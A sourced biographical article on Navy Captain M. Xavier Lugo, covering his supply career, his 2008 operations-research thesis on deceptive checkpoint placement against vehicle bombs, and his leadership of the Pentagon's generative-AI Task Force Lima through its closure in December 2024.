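# Capt. M. Xavier Lugo: US Navy career and path to Task Force Lima

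## An engineer in the Navy Supply Corps: the career before 2023

Captain M. Xavier Lugo is a United States Navy supply officer who became publicly known as the head of Task Force Lima, the Department of Defense's study of generative artificial intelligence. Generative AI, which includes the large language models behind ChatGPT, produces text, images or computer code in response to a request. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for data, analytics and AI, announced the task force on 10 August 2023 and introduced Lugo as its mission commander (CDAO, 2023). He already belonged to the office's Algorithmic Warfare Directorate.

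Lugo is a captain, the Navy's highest rank below admiral and the equivalent of a colonel in the Army or Air Force. The Navy does not appear to have published a biography of him, and no public profile names the university where he studied engineering, the ships he served in or any command he held before the task force. Public information about his earlier career comes from interviews he gave after his appointment and from two older lists, one of promotions and one of graduate theses.

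### The Supply Corps

The Navy separates the officers who command ships and fly aircraft from the specialists in its staff corps, such as doctors, lawyers, chaplains and civil engineers. The Supply Corps is the staff corps for logistics and handles supplies, spare parts, contracts and budgets. A 26-year veteran of the corps told Supply Chain World (2024) that its officers usually serve aboard a ship or at a naval base and are responsible for supplying the fleet.

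Supply officers at sea manage services as well as spare parts. DVIDS, the US military's media service, profiled a lieutenant whose work as a supply officer includes a logistics support center, food service, retail sales and disbursing (the handling of pay and cash) for a crew of 330. In NAVSUP (2020), a magazine of the Naval Supply Systems Command, the Chief of Supply Corps counted more than 25,000 active and reserve officers and enlisted personnel in the supply community, plus over 7,000 civil servants.

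Careers in the corps include postings at sea and ashore. Captain Josh Hill, whose biography NAVSUP does publish, was supply officer of a frigate and of the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt*, and handled disbursing, sales and food service aboard a third ship. He also directed contracts at a NAVSUP command in Philadelphia. Lugo probably followed a similar path, since few supply officers reach captain without sea duty, but his postings before the last one are unknown.

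### What Lugo and the press have reported

The fullest press account of Lugo's earlier career is *Task Force Lima chief gives first look at DOD's vision* (2023), which the defense technology news site DefenseScoop published on 27 September, seven weeks after his appointment. It reported that Lugo had served in the Navy for 28 years, had long experience in supply work, had trained as a mechanical engineer and had written code since high school. He also held a degree from the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, in operations research, which uses mathematical models to find the best way to use limited resources. In his previous assignment, he had worked to modernize logistics information technology across the Navy. Lugo told the site that he was "very familiar" with how AI works and how it uses data.

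DefenseScoop later repeated these facts several times. *Capt. M. Xavier Lugo*, a short biography by Mitchell, the site's executive editor, reused the September wording almost unchanged. *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*, an interview from late 2023, again called him a 28-year officer. *Task Force Lima preps new space for generative AI experimentation*, from 2024, repeated the details about the Supply Corps, the engineering degree and the high-school coding. Because the four articles come from one newsroom and share the same phrases, they are best treated as a single source.

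Lugo described his own background on 26 March 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, when the moderator, Gregory Allen, asked how he had come to work on military AI. In the transcript, CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024), Lugo said that as a supply officer he had been "dealing with data throughout my whole career". He said he had a degree in mechanical engineering, had always been interested in where engineering and data meet, and was also an operations research analyst. Just before his tour at the time, he added, he had been modernizing the Navy's logistics IT.

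The two accounts agree where they overlap, but they are not fully independent, because DefenseScoop interviewed Lugo and presumably got much of its background from him. Only DefenseScoop reports that he has coded since high school.

### Modernizing the Navy's logistics IT

Lugo told CSIS that before he moved to AI, he worked in OPNAV, the Chief of Naval Operations' headquarters staff in the Pentagon. His task was to combine more than 200 legacy systems, old software still in use because people's daily work depends on it, into new technology that would include AI and analytics. This is the only one of his jobs before AI that anyone has described in public.

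Official biographies of two other men give a better idea of what such work involves. Louis Koplin managed the logistics IT portfolio in N4, the logistics branch of the same headquarters staff. That portfolio spanned over 2,000 systems and applications, according to *Louis A. Koplin*, a biography from PEO Digital, the Navy program office he later led. Quinn Daniels is technical director of the program office that buys, fields and maintains the Navy's logistics software. His speaker biography at AFCEA NOVA, a professional association for defense technology, lists more than 200 systems with more than 250,000 users.

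The two counts differ by a factor of ten. Koplin's count includes applications as well as systems, and his portfolio may have been wider than one program office's, which would explain most of the gap. Lugo's figure matches Daniels's, so they were probably describing roughly the same set of programs.

Daniels's biography divides the modernization into five lines of effort:

- maintenance, repair and overhaul
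- supply chain management
- product lifecycle management, which connects the engineering design of equipment with its configuration and its maintenance
- an integrated data environment for logistics
- integration and infrastructure

Commercial off-the-shelf software, meaning products that companies already sell, is to form the base of the new arrangement.

Having hundreds of separate programs causes trouble even in an ordinary repair. Suppose a pump fails on a ship. A technician records the fault in a maintenance program, a supply clerk orders the replacement in another, and an engineer ashore uses a third to record which version of the pump the ship carries. If the three programs cannot exchange records, somebody has to retype the part number, and eventually a typing error brings the wrong pump. Consolidation means working out which old programs do the same job, moving their records into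 shared software and then switching the old ones off. This is slow because the fleet still needs spare parts while the change is being made.

It also matters for AI, because a model that predicts which pumps will fail needs combined maintenance and supply records, which are very hard to get from scattered legacy systems. Daniels's biography lists machine learning among the uses of the consolidated data. Lugo had therefore encountered AI as a practical logistics question before he joined an AI office, though he has not described any particular AI tool he put into service there.

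Lugo's exact role is less clear because he has given neither his title nor his branch. Headquarters staff generally set requirements and budgets, while program offices such as Daniels's buy and field the software. Koplin's position in N4 doesn't prove that Lugo worked there too. The subject was a normal one for a supply officer. The 26-year veteran in the Supply Chain World interview, whose subspecialty was supply chain information technology, became NAVSUP's chief information officer after leaving active duty.

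### One officer under several names

The M in "M. Xavier Lugo" stands for Manuel. The official announcement, Seapower magazine's copy of the Defense Department release and most of the press use only the initial. Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’*, a report on a talk he gave at a CDAO symposium, names the mission commander of Task Force Lima as "Captain Manuel Xavier Lugo". Only one person held that post, so both names refer to the same man.

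Lugo's first name, Manuel, leads to two earlier records. On 4 May 2017 the acting Secretary of the Navy, Sean Stackley, announced the staff corps officers whom a board had selected for promotion to captain. A career blog for Navy doctors reproduced his message in full on a page now headed *FY18 Medical Corps O5 Promotion List*. The message lists "Lugo Manuel X" under "Supply Corps", fifteenth in seniority among 31 selected officers. The first name, middle initial, corps and pending rank of captain all fit.

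The second record is the Naval Postgraduate School faculty page *Dr. Javier Salmerón*, where Salmerón, a professor of operations research, lists the master's theses he has supervised. The list includes a 2008 thesis by "LCDR Manuel Lugo". LCDR stands for lieutenant commander, two ranks below captain.

This match is weaker than the first because the professor's list gives no middle initial or corps. But the school and degree on the list match those DefenseScoop reported, and a lieutenant commander in 2008 could very well be up for captain nine years later. It is conceivable but very unlikely that another Manuel Lugo had the same degree from the same school and held the right rank in the right year.

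### Dates

The table sets out the career in order and separates what a source records from what has to be worked out.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About March 1995 | Joins the Navy | Inferred from lengths of service in DefenseScoop and CSIS |
| 2008 | Lieutenant commander; master's thesis in operations research | Recorded by the Naval Postgraduate School; that this is the same Lugo is an inference, though a strong one |
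| Between 2008 and 2017 | Becomes a commander, the rank between lieutenant commander and captain | Inferred from the ranks before and after |
| May 2017 | Selected for captain | Recorded in the Navy message in *FY18 Medical Corps O5 Promotion List* |
| Probably late 2017 or 2018 | Takes up the rank of captain | Inferred from the promotion year |
| Until the first half of 2022 | Modernizes logistics IT within OPNAV | Job recorded by CSIS; end date inferred, start date unknown |
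| First half of 2022 | Moves to the department's AI center | Move recorded by CSIS; date inferred |
| August 2023 | Mission commander of Task Force Lima | Recorded by CDAO |

Lugo had completed 28 full years of service in late September 2023, so he joined between the autumn of 1994 and the autumn of 1995. In March 2024, he put his service at "30 years, close to, this March – coming March". If he meant March 2025, he joined in March 1995, which fits that range, whereas 30 years in March 2024 would mean he joined in March 1994, which is too early. March 1995 is therefore the better guess, although the remark is weak evidence for an exact month because he corrected himself mid-sentence. Joining in 1995 would also mean that he was selected for captain after 22 years of service, about the usual point in a Navy career.

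Stackley told the officers on the list that his message did not itself promote anyone and that later messages would normally authorize promotions. The list was for fiscal year 2018, so Lugo most likely became a captain between October 2017 and September 2018. He held the rank by August 2023, when CDAO introduced him as a captain.

Lugo had worked in the department's AI office for more than a year before Task Force Lima existed, though DefenseScoop's phrase "previous assignment" could suggest that he came straight from logistics software. He told CSIS that he first joined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's earlier AI organization, about 30 days before it was converted into CDAO. CDAO began initial operations in February 2022 and reached full operations that June, so he arrived around January or around May 2022, depending on which date he meant.

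## Graduate study in operations research and the 2008 thesis

Lugo received a Master of Science in operations research from the Naval Postgraduate School in March 2008, as a lieutenant commander. The school's commencement program (2008) lists him as "LCDR Manuel X. Lugo, USN", while his advisor's list of theses omits the middle initial. Admiral Gary Roughead, then Chief of Naval Operations, spoke at the ceremony on 28 March, according to MarineLink's *CNO Delivers Keynote Speech at NPS Winter Graduation* (2008).

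Twelve officers graduated in the subject that day. The only mark beside Lugo's name is a plus sign, which eight of the twelve had. It stands for joint professional military education, courses on how the services plan and operate together. One classmate graduated with distinction and three had a mark for an outstanding thesis. Lugo had neither, and he is not listed among the winners of the graduation awards.

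His thesis, "Deceptive Tactics for Protecting Cities Against Vehicle Borne Improvised Explosive Devices", was about defending against homemade bombs carried in cars or trucks, a subject some distance from a supply officer's work in logistics. The Center for Infrastructure Defense, a research center at the school, lists it in *Past Theses* under "Weapons of Mass Destruction", beside theses on a smuggled nuclear warhead and the US stockpile of chemical weapons.

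Lugo's thesis was close to the interests of his advisor, Javier Salmerón, who works on optimization, including attacks on power grids and other networks. Salmerón's project list at the Naval Postgraduate School includes two related entries from 2008, neither of which mentions Lugo. One is a project for the Center for Army Analysis that grew into a study of "deception tactics" by a defender. The other is about intercepting bomb components as smugglers move them by road.

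The only source here for the content of the thesis is a later article by Lugo's advisor, *Deception Tactics for Network Interdiction* (Salmerón, 2011), published online in September 2011 and in print in the journal *Networks* in 2012. Salmerón cites the thesis for the ways attackers might behave and describes his own four attacker behaviors as "similar to those proposed" in it. The article's formulas, test network and results are Salmerón's. The two titles suggest that Lugo worked on an earlier form of the same problem, but Salmerón does not say how much of the model came from Lugo.

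### Checkpoints, hidden sensors and decoys

Network interdiction is the branch of operations research that studies conflicts in which one side tries to use a network and the other tries to obstruct it. Here the network is a set of roads. Suicide bombers each drive toward one of several possible targets, and the defender wants to stop them on the way. Salmerón chose this case to make the explanation concrete and notes that the same methods could be used against weapon smuggling or drug traffic.

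The defender moves first and has a limited number of devices of three kinds:

- **Visible checkpoints.** Attackers can see them and know how likely a checkpoint is to catch them. A post that inspects one vehicle in every ten would be an example.
- **Hidden sensors**, which Salmerón calls traps. Only the defender knows where they are, so an attacker takes the road for an ordinary one.
- **Decoys**, such as a surveillance camera that nobody is watching. Attackers see them and think them more effective than they are.

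An attacker still faces a small risk on a road with no device, for example from a passing police patrol. Each road has at most one device, and a device can stop more than one attacker.

An attacker's chance of getting through undetected is the product of the chances on each road along the route. If a route has three roads and the attacker has a 95% chance on each, the chance for the whole route is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. If the defender hides a sensor on the middle road that catches 35% of attackers, the real chance drops to 0.95 × 0.65 × 0.95, or about 59%, but the attacker still believes it is 86% and has no reason to change course. If the defender instead places a decoy there that looks 60% effective, the attacker puts the chance at about 36% and will probably look for another route, though the real chance is still 86%.

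Each attacker also has a value, which stands for the damage a successful attack would do. A truck bomb would have a higher value than a car bomb. The defender places the devices so as to minimize

V = Σ (value of attacker × actual chance of getting through),

where the sum runs over all the attackers. Each attacker, meanwhile, picks the route with the highest *perceived* chance of getting through. The defender gains from deception whenever the perceived chances lead an attacker onto a route that is really worse.

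That mismatch also makes the problem hard to solve. In an ordinary defender-attacker model, one side tries to minimize the same number that the other tries to maximize, and a standard technique merges their two problems into one. The technique fails when the two sides use different numbers. Salmerón first takes logarithms, which turn the attacker's product into a sum, so that finding the attacker's preferred route becomes a shortest-path problem like the one a navigation app solves. He then adds conditions to the defender's problem that hold only if every attacker is on the route that looks best to that attacker. The result is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some of the decisions (here, whether to put a device on a road) are yes or no.

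Even a small network requires substantial computation. Salmerón tested 135 combinations of up to eight devices, allowing 30 minutes for each on a laptop. Solving the program directly came within 1% of a proven optimum in 75 cases. Benders decomposition, which alternates between proposing placements and calculating the attackers' responses, did so in 114. In 20 cases, neither method reached that threshold within the time limit.

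### Four ways an attacker might behave

The calculation so far assumes that the attacker believes what is visible and plans the best route based on it. Salmerón calls this behavior pseudo-optimal, and it is what the defender hopes for.

A skeptical attacker works out the same route but distrusts it and rejects one of its roads at random. In one version the attacker replans before setting out, and in the other the attacker follows the original route as far as the rejected road and replans from there. Since the result depends on which road the attacker rejects, Salmerón ran every possibility and reported the average.

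An indifferent attacker takes the shortest route by distance and ignores the defenses. A fully informed attacker, called "cognizant" in the article, recognizes the decoys, knows where the hidden sensors are and plans with the true probabilities. Deception is useless against this attacker, although a hidden sensor can still detect the attacker if the route has to pass it.

### A worked example

Salmerón tested the model on a hypothetical network of 53 points joined by 196 one-way links. Three attackers, A, B and C, have values of 20, 30 and 50. Each has two possible targets and can start from any of four places. Depending on the type of road, the chance of detection is about 3% to 11% on an undefended road and 25% to 50% on a road with a checkpoint.

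With no added defenses, the attackers' best routes give them chances of 82.3%, 79.2% and 76.2%. The expected value that gets through is therefore

20 × 0.823 + 30 × 0.792 + 50 × 0.762 = 78.3,

out of a possible 100. Three well-placed checkpoints cut this to 70.6. The table shows what happens to that figure under each behavior when the defender adds two deceptive devices to the three checkpoints. "Checkpoints first" means that the defender leaves the checkpoints where they would go without any deception and only then places the rest.

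| Added to three checkpoints | Believing | Skeptical, replans at start | Skeptical, replans on the way | Indifferent | Fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.6 | 69.3 | 67.7 | 62.3 | 70.6 |
| One sensor, one decoy, all placed together | 57.8 | 65.9 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 74.3 |
| One sensor, one decoy, checkpoints first | 57.8 | 65.9 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 70.6 |
| Two sensors, either order | 59.0 | 61.2 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 70.4 |
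| Two decoys, all placed together | 62.6 | 67.1 | 63.1 | 60.0 | 78.3 |
| Two decoys, checkpoints first | 68.0 | 67.2 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 70.6 |

If the attackers are deceived, adding one hidden sensor and one decoy lowers the figure from 70.6 to 57.8, a large improvement for two devices. The figure falls by only 3.4 points against skeptics who replan at the start, and it does not fall against indifferent attackers. If the attackers are fully informed, the figure is 74.3, which is worse for the defender than using the checkpoints alone.

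The placement of the real checkpoints explains this. The two plans with one sensor and one decoy use the same five roads and put the sensor in the same place, but the decoy and one checkpoint trade places. When the defender places everything together, the decoy is on the last road of C's best route, and the checkpoint that would have been there is on a different road. Attackers who believe the decoy is real apparently avoid both roads, so the swap doesn't affect them. If C, the most dangerous of the three attackers, knows about the decoy, C drives past it with the same 76.2% chance as in an undefended network.

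Fixing the checkpoints first puts the real checkpoint back on C's road. The figure for deceived attackers is still 57.8, and the figure for informed attackers returns to 70.6. No attacker can do better than 70.6 against the full plan, because extra sensors and decoys can't raise anyone's real chance of getting through. In this case, the added protection doesn't weaken the defense against deceived attackers, because the optimization had two equally good answers for them and happened to return the riskier one.

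With two decoys and no sensors, the plan that places checkpoints and decoys at the same time clusters them around C's two targets. The decoys look so forbidding that C chooses to go through a real checkpoint instead, and the result is 62.6. But if C sees through the decoys, the figure rises to 78.3, the same as with no defenses. Placing the checkpoints first brings back the limit of 70.6 for an attacker who sees through the decoys, but it raises the figure for a deceived attacker to 68.0, which removes most of the decoys' benefit. Salmerón does not think the choice between these two plans is obvious.

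Hidden sensors are the safer form of deception in these results. Two of them do nearly as well as the mixed pair against believing attackers and better against indifferent ones. The informed case stays at 70.4 however the defender places them. A decoy is worthless if it fools nobody, but a hidden sensor can still detect a driver who never thought about the defenses.

Sensors also depend on the other devices to divert attackers toward them. Salmerón fitted a simple regression to the results of his 135 combinations, all of which assumed believing attackers. On average, each sensor lowered the figure by about 5.4 points, compared with about 4 for a checkpoint or a decoy. A second regression, which fitted the results better, allowed for devices working together. In this regression, a sensor by itself lowered the figure by only 2.6 points, slightly less than a checkpoint or a decoy did, but every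 pairing of a sensor with one of those devices lowered it by roughly another 0.9.

### Planning for more than one behavior

Placing the checkpoints first is a rough safeguard, and it can leave the positions of some sensors undecided. Salmerón describes a case with four checkpoints and four sensors in which two sensors are enough to cover the believing attacker's whole route, and the method provides no basis for placing the other two.

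His alternative gives each behavior a weight and minimizes the weighted total. He left out the skeptics because the model cannot directly represent their random replanning. In his demonstration, a single attacker, A, faces four checkpoints and four hidden sensors, and the defender divides the weight between the believing and fully informed versions of A. The percentages are A's actual chances of getting through.

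| Weight on believing / informed | Believing A | Informed A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 27.8% | 68.8% |
| 75 / 25 | 28.7% | 64.1% |
| 50 / 50 or 25 / 75 | 38.4% | 53.3% |
| 0 / 100 | 46.9% | 50.9% |

The first plan relies on deceiving the attacker. A deceived attacker drives through all four sensors, while an informed one reaches the other target without passing any. Giving the informed case a quarter of the weight raises A's chance by only 0.9 points if A is deceived and lowers it by 4.7 if A is informed. The last step is less favorable to the defender, since it raises A's chance by 8.5 points if A is deceived and lowers it by only 2.4 if A is informed. A defender who doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect would probably choose a plan from the middle rows.

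The weights have to come from outside the model. Salmerón's case for deception assumes that the defender has credible information about how attackers behave, which a made-up network cannot provide. He also treats each attacker's type as fixed, though he suggests that real attackers might change. For instance, an attacker might grow suspicious if the best-looking route stays clear after the visible defenses go up, and start choosing roads at random. He thought that modeling this would require particularly complicated assumptions about data and was probably beyond the optimization techniques of the time, unless they were combined with simulation.

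## Task Force Lima and his other posts at CDAO

Fifteen years after his thesis, Lugo was leading Task Force Lima, which studied generative AI for the Defense Department. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks chartered the task force on 10 August 2023 in a memo to senior leaders, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She chose CDAO's Algorithmic Warfare Directorate, where Lugo already worked, to chair it, but did not name a commander. CDAO named Lugo commander in its announcement the same day.

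### How he got the job

Lugo started work before the announcement. He told CSIS that after receiving a warning order, the military's advance notice of a mission, he had two months to set up a "phase zero" of the task force. He had therefore been chosen by about June 2023, when he had been in the department's AI organization for more than a year.

No source explains why Lugo got the command. CDAO's announcement gives no reason, and DefenseScoop wrote only that he "was tapped". Lugo told DefenseScoop in September 2023 that he had "been lucky". He argued that military officers belonged in the work because the uses were military and officers brought a "practical flavor" to the technical side. He described CDAO's job as putting models to use and letting others build them.

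The most likely explanation for Lugo's appointment is that Hicks had assigned the task force to his directorate, where he was a senior officer with a background in data and software. He also met very frequently with Craig Martell, CDAO's chief and a former head of machine learning at Lyft, but those meetings took place after the appointment and don't show how it came about.

### The mandate and the team

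Hicks told the task force to develop, evaluate, recommend and monitor generative AI across the department. It could draft guidance and make recommendations, but other bodies had to turn them into policy. It shared its lessons with the department's Responsible AI Working Council, and issues could go from there to the CDAO Council and then to the deputy secretary's management group.

The memo also set five objectives:

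- speed up promising projects
- connect scattered research efforts into one community
- work out what the technology would require in doctrine, training, equipment, staffing and policy
- educate the workforce in responsible use
- coordinate with other agencies, foreign partners, universities, civil society and industry

Lugo's team drew people from the offices of the department's senior civilian officials, the Joint Staff, the military services, other defense agencies and the intelligence community. Companies and universities contributed subject experts. Lugo told DefenseScoop in an autumn 2023 interview that he had a core team of about 15 and close to 500 other contacts, for whom the task force was in effect a secondary duty. He said some of the 500 were only watching, while others were asking him to put them to work.

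The name came from the radio alphabet, in which "Lima" stands for L. Lugo explained at CSIS that during phase zero the planners were thinking mostly of large language models. They had widened the subject to generative AI by the time Hicks signed the charter, but they kept the name. Hicks gave the task force 18 months, which would have run to February 2025. Lugo welcomed the limit because he thought that without one the task force would study the problem forever.

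### Learning, accelerating and guiding

In the autumn of 2023, Lugo described three phases of the task force's work. The task force would first learn what people in the department wanted from generative AI and what they were already doing with it. It would then accelerate selected projects by working with the units that ran them. In the final phase, guiding, it would use the results to compile test methods, risk assessments and ways of reducing risk for the CDAO Council to consider as policy.

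By March 2024 he was describing the three as "lines of effort" that ran side by side. This fits what happened better, because some of the guidance came almost first. Lugo said at CSIS that the task force produced interim guidance for the department within 30 days of its establishment. In the interview published on 27 September 2023, however, he spoke of issuing such guidance "soon", so the draft may have been ready by early September and distributed later.

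The guidance made two main points. Existing rules still applied to new tools, so nobody could paste protected information into a public chatbot. A human was always accountable, so an officer who signed a report could not blame the model for its errors. CDAO's leaders approved the draft, but its classification kept it from circulating widely. The services could still set stricter rules. The Space Force temporarily stopped its personnel from using web-based tools such as ChatGPT. Lugo knew of the order beforehand and saw no reason to try to change it.

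For the accelerating part, the task force worked with the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of trials that CDAO held every 90 days with military commands. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the series, described one test from March 2024 at CSIS. Participants had to recommend quickly how to move supplies. Some had a generative AI tool that showed its sources, and the rest did not. Strohmeyer said such tools had proved valuable in the experiments for searching large amounts of open-source information and for writing first drafts that a human would then edit. He gave no scores or times, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

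### What people wanted generative AI for

The task force used an online portal to collect "use cases", meaning proposals for particular jobs that generative AI might do, from across the department. Submissions came from junior enlisted personnel as well as from Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Generative AI Task Force Releasing New Exploration Tool Soon*, Lugo called this a pull approach because the ideas came from prospective users rather than from headquarters.

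The count was about 180 in the autumn of 2023. The Department of Defense's *Trust, Responsibility at Core of DoD Approach to AI* (2023) reports that William Streilein, CDAO's chief technology officer, put it at nearly 200 that December. Lugo still gave the figure as 180 in February 2024, probably out of habit, but said it was close to 230 in late March.

Most of the proposals were modest. In February Lugo estimated that roughly 60% of them, or about 110 of the 180, asked only for a chatbot, Nextgov reported. Other examples were:

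- answering questions about personnel rules and procedures
- debugging software
- speeding up the analysis of bomb damage
- summarizing open-source and classified documents
- helping chaplains write sermons

Some units had begun using the tools before the task force asked. Hicks told reporters that a few had adapted existing models with the department's own data, but she thought it was too early to call most of these projects operational.

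Lugo later told DefenseScoop that the uses fell into three kinds. The first was writing and summarizing text. The second was asking questions about data. He said an Air Force maintainer could already ask to see a particular pump's performance over the past week. The third was writing code and talking to machines, as when a fighter pilot tells a display what to show instead of working through menus. The task force had only begun work on this third kind, though Lugo said someone in the department, whom he would not identify, was already using it.

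Each use needed its own standard of reliability. Lugo gave the example of a tool that summarizes a day's email but omits the one message about a mandatory meeting with the boss. The same tool might be adequate for summarizing newsletters. CDAO therefore asked the task force for "acceptability criteria", which define how well a model must perform a given job, and a "maturity model", which rates how well it does perform. Lugo compared the criteria to road conditions and the maturity levels to a self-driving car's abilities, since a car that is safe on a dry highway may not be safe on ice.

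He also wondered whether the department would still have experts who could check a model's work in a generation or two if machines took over the tasks people learn from. Experts could check that work because they had once done it themselves.

### Two titles in the spring of 2024

Lugo spoke in the main ballroom at CDAO's symposium in Washington on 22 February 2024 (Payne (2024), in *CDAO’s CAPT M.X. Lugo Addresses Main Ballroom Audience*). He told the audience that people would become comfortable with the technology only by using it, and added that "it's the only way that we're going to learn the limits".

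A month later, at the CSIS event on 26 March, the moderator introduced Lugo as a division chief for AI scaffolding and integration in the algorithmic warfare group, a second job alongside the task force. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, used the same title in its report that day. Three weeks later, the Defense Mavericks podcast episode *Task Force Lima's Mission and Challenges with Captain Manuel Xavier Lugo* (2024) used a different title for him.

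| Date | Title besides commander of Task Force Lima | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August 2023 | Member of the Algorithmic Warfare Directorate | CDAO |
| 26 March 2024 | Division chief for AI scaffolding and integration | CSIS, MeriTalk |
| 16 April 2024 | Head of AI initiatives and capability delivery | Defense Mavericks |

Nobody has explained how the last two titles relate. They are probably two names for one job. They appear only three weeks apart, the podcast episode may have been recorded some time before its release, and both titles suit an officer who provided shared AI tools to other people's programs. A reorganization or a change of post in early April is possible, but the only evidence for either is the difference between the titles. The title the podcast gave Lugo deserves some weight because the episode notes call him a "fellow CDAO leader" of the host, who presumably knew what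 Lugo's job was.

The date he became division chief is also unknown, but it may have been before the task force existed. In the August 2023 announcement he already listed "enabling AI scaffolding" among what the task force would provide, and "member" of a directorate could describe the chief of one of its divisions.

### Alpha-I

As division chief, Lugo was responsible for Alpha-I (also written Alpha 1 or Alpha-1), which he described as a portfolio of services and insisted was not a platform. It belonged to AI scaffolding, a wider effort to provide the tools and safeguards that AI projects need, and was the part of that effort then gaining momentum. Congress first funded Alpha-I in the fiscal year 2024 budget, which it did not pass until March 2024, almost six months into that fiscal year.

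Alpha-I's first service was data labeling. Software that learns to recognize ships needs thousands of images in which somebody has already marked the ships. The more advanced military programs had each arranged their own labeling, often with incompatible tools and under terms that kept the government from sharing the labeled data or, in some cases, owning it. Alpha-I offered labeling to all of them from one source. If one program needed less than it had planned for, Lugo could give the spare capacity to another.

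The Marine Corps' Smart Sensor, the Coast Guard's Maritime Object Detection and the Navy's Harbinger programs were using the service by March 2024. The Army's Project Linchpin, which supports several Army AI programs, also joined, and Lugo estimated that this let it start labeling 18 months to two years ahead of schedule. He was assessing a service he ran himself, and nobody from the Army was on the panel to confirm the estimate.

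Participation was voluntary. In return for the help, a program had to share its data with the rest of the department and use tools that worked with everyone else's. *CDAO’s Alpha-1 Portfolio Advances Pentagon’s AI Technology Development* (Cooper, 2024) lists testing and evaluation and shared catalogs of models among Alpha-1's other capabilities. The arrangement somewhat resembles Lugo's earlier work on logistics software, where separate offices also had separate systems for similar jobs.

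Alpha-I had three branches. One covered traditional AI, such as image recognition, and a second covered generative AI, which tied the portfolio to Task Force Lima. The third supported autonomous vehicles, including those in Replicator, a Pentagon drone initiative. This branch helped only with perception, such as identifying what a camera has seen, and left control of the vehicles to the programs that built them.

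### The delayed sandbox

The generative AI branch was also to pay for a "sandbox", a protected space in which staff could try approved models on real Defense Department data. Lugo compared the department to a zoo and the sandboxes to cages inside it, with public tools out in the wild. But the newest models were among the public tools, and a model that a company had cut off from its own systems for safety could soon become outdated. He asked industry to solve this problem.

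The sandbox took longer than he expected. At the February symposium he promised it within 30 days. After the CSIS event he said only that it would come "soon", and he pointed to the lag between Congress passing a budget and an office being able to spend the money. In December 2024 CDAO was still planning to open two sandboxes in mid-January, each with a different cloud provider, and two more by the summer. The sources do not show whether an earlier version opened before then. Staff had other places to experiment by that time, since CDAO's report that month mentions two secured chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT.

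### The end of the task force

Radha Plumb, who had succeeded Martell as head of CDAO, closed Task Force Lima on 11 December 2024, 16 months after Hicks chartered it and two months before its deadline. AFCEA reported that Plumb told journalists the task force had submitted a detailed report, and that she released a summary of it that day. She said the task force had analyzed hundreds of tasks and grouped them into 15 areas, some in warfighting, such as operational planning, and others in administration, such as finance and health care.

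CDAO's three-page *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) does not mention Lugo. It found many uses for generative AI, but also false answers, security weaknesses, poor testing methods, and reasoning that users could not inspect. Even the most advanced pilot projects were short of computing power. Procurement rules designed for hardware slowed the work, as did the process for approving software on military networks.

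In September 2023 Lugo said the department had not decided whether to build its own models. By March 2024 he saw no point in competing with the handful of companies that could spend half a billion dollars on one, though he did not rule out smaller models for special purposes. The summary settled the question by recommending that the department rely on commercial products and save its research money for military tasks that those products cannot handle.

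Lugo had also said that he would not call the mission complete until every task was either finished or handed to another office. He suggested that cybersecurity documents, for example, might go to the department's chief information officer. The summary divides the remaining work into eight areas, all led by CDAO, with the chief information officer and others in support. The work therefore passed mostly from a temporary part of CDAO to its permanent parts.

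A new unit took over the practical side. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* described the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which CDAO set up with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley. It started with $100 million:

- $40 million for contracts with small businesses
- $35 million for four pilot projects with advanced models
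- $20 million for computing power and sandboxes
- $5 million for quick experiments with users

The pilots were to come from the 15 areas the task force had identified. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, Jon Elliott, the cell's deputy director, called it the "natural evolution" of Task Force Lima.

CDAO has since moved from experiments to general use. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a newer CDAO task force that helps military units work with GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI service. By September 2026 the service had about half a million "power users", according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026).

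### Lugo after April 2024

Plumb said some of the task force's leaders would join the new cell and others would move to different CDAO projects. She gave no names, so it is unclear whether Lugo did either, or whether he was still in command when the task force closed.

The last dated source on him is an 81-second video from the BRAVO 11 hackathon, which CDAO published on 19 April 2024 (Taranto (2024), in *Capt. Lugo Part 1 Interview at BRAVO 11 Hackathon*). That may be the publication date rather than the interview date. There appears to be no public notice of a later post or of his retirement in 2025 or 2026.

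Lugo may well have retired. US law generally requires Navy captains to leave active duty after 30 years as commissioned officers. If he received his commission when he joined the Navy, around March 1995, he reached that limit around spring 2025, a few months after the task force closed.
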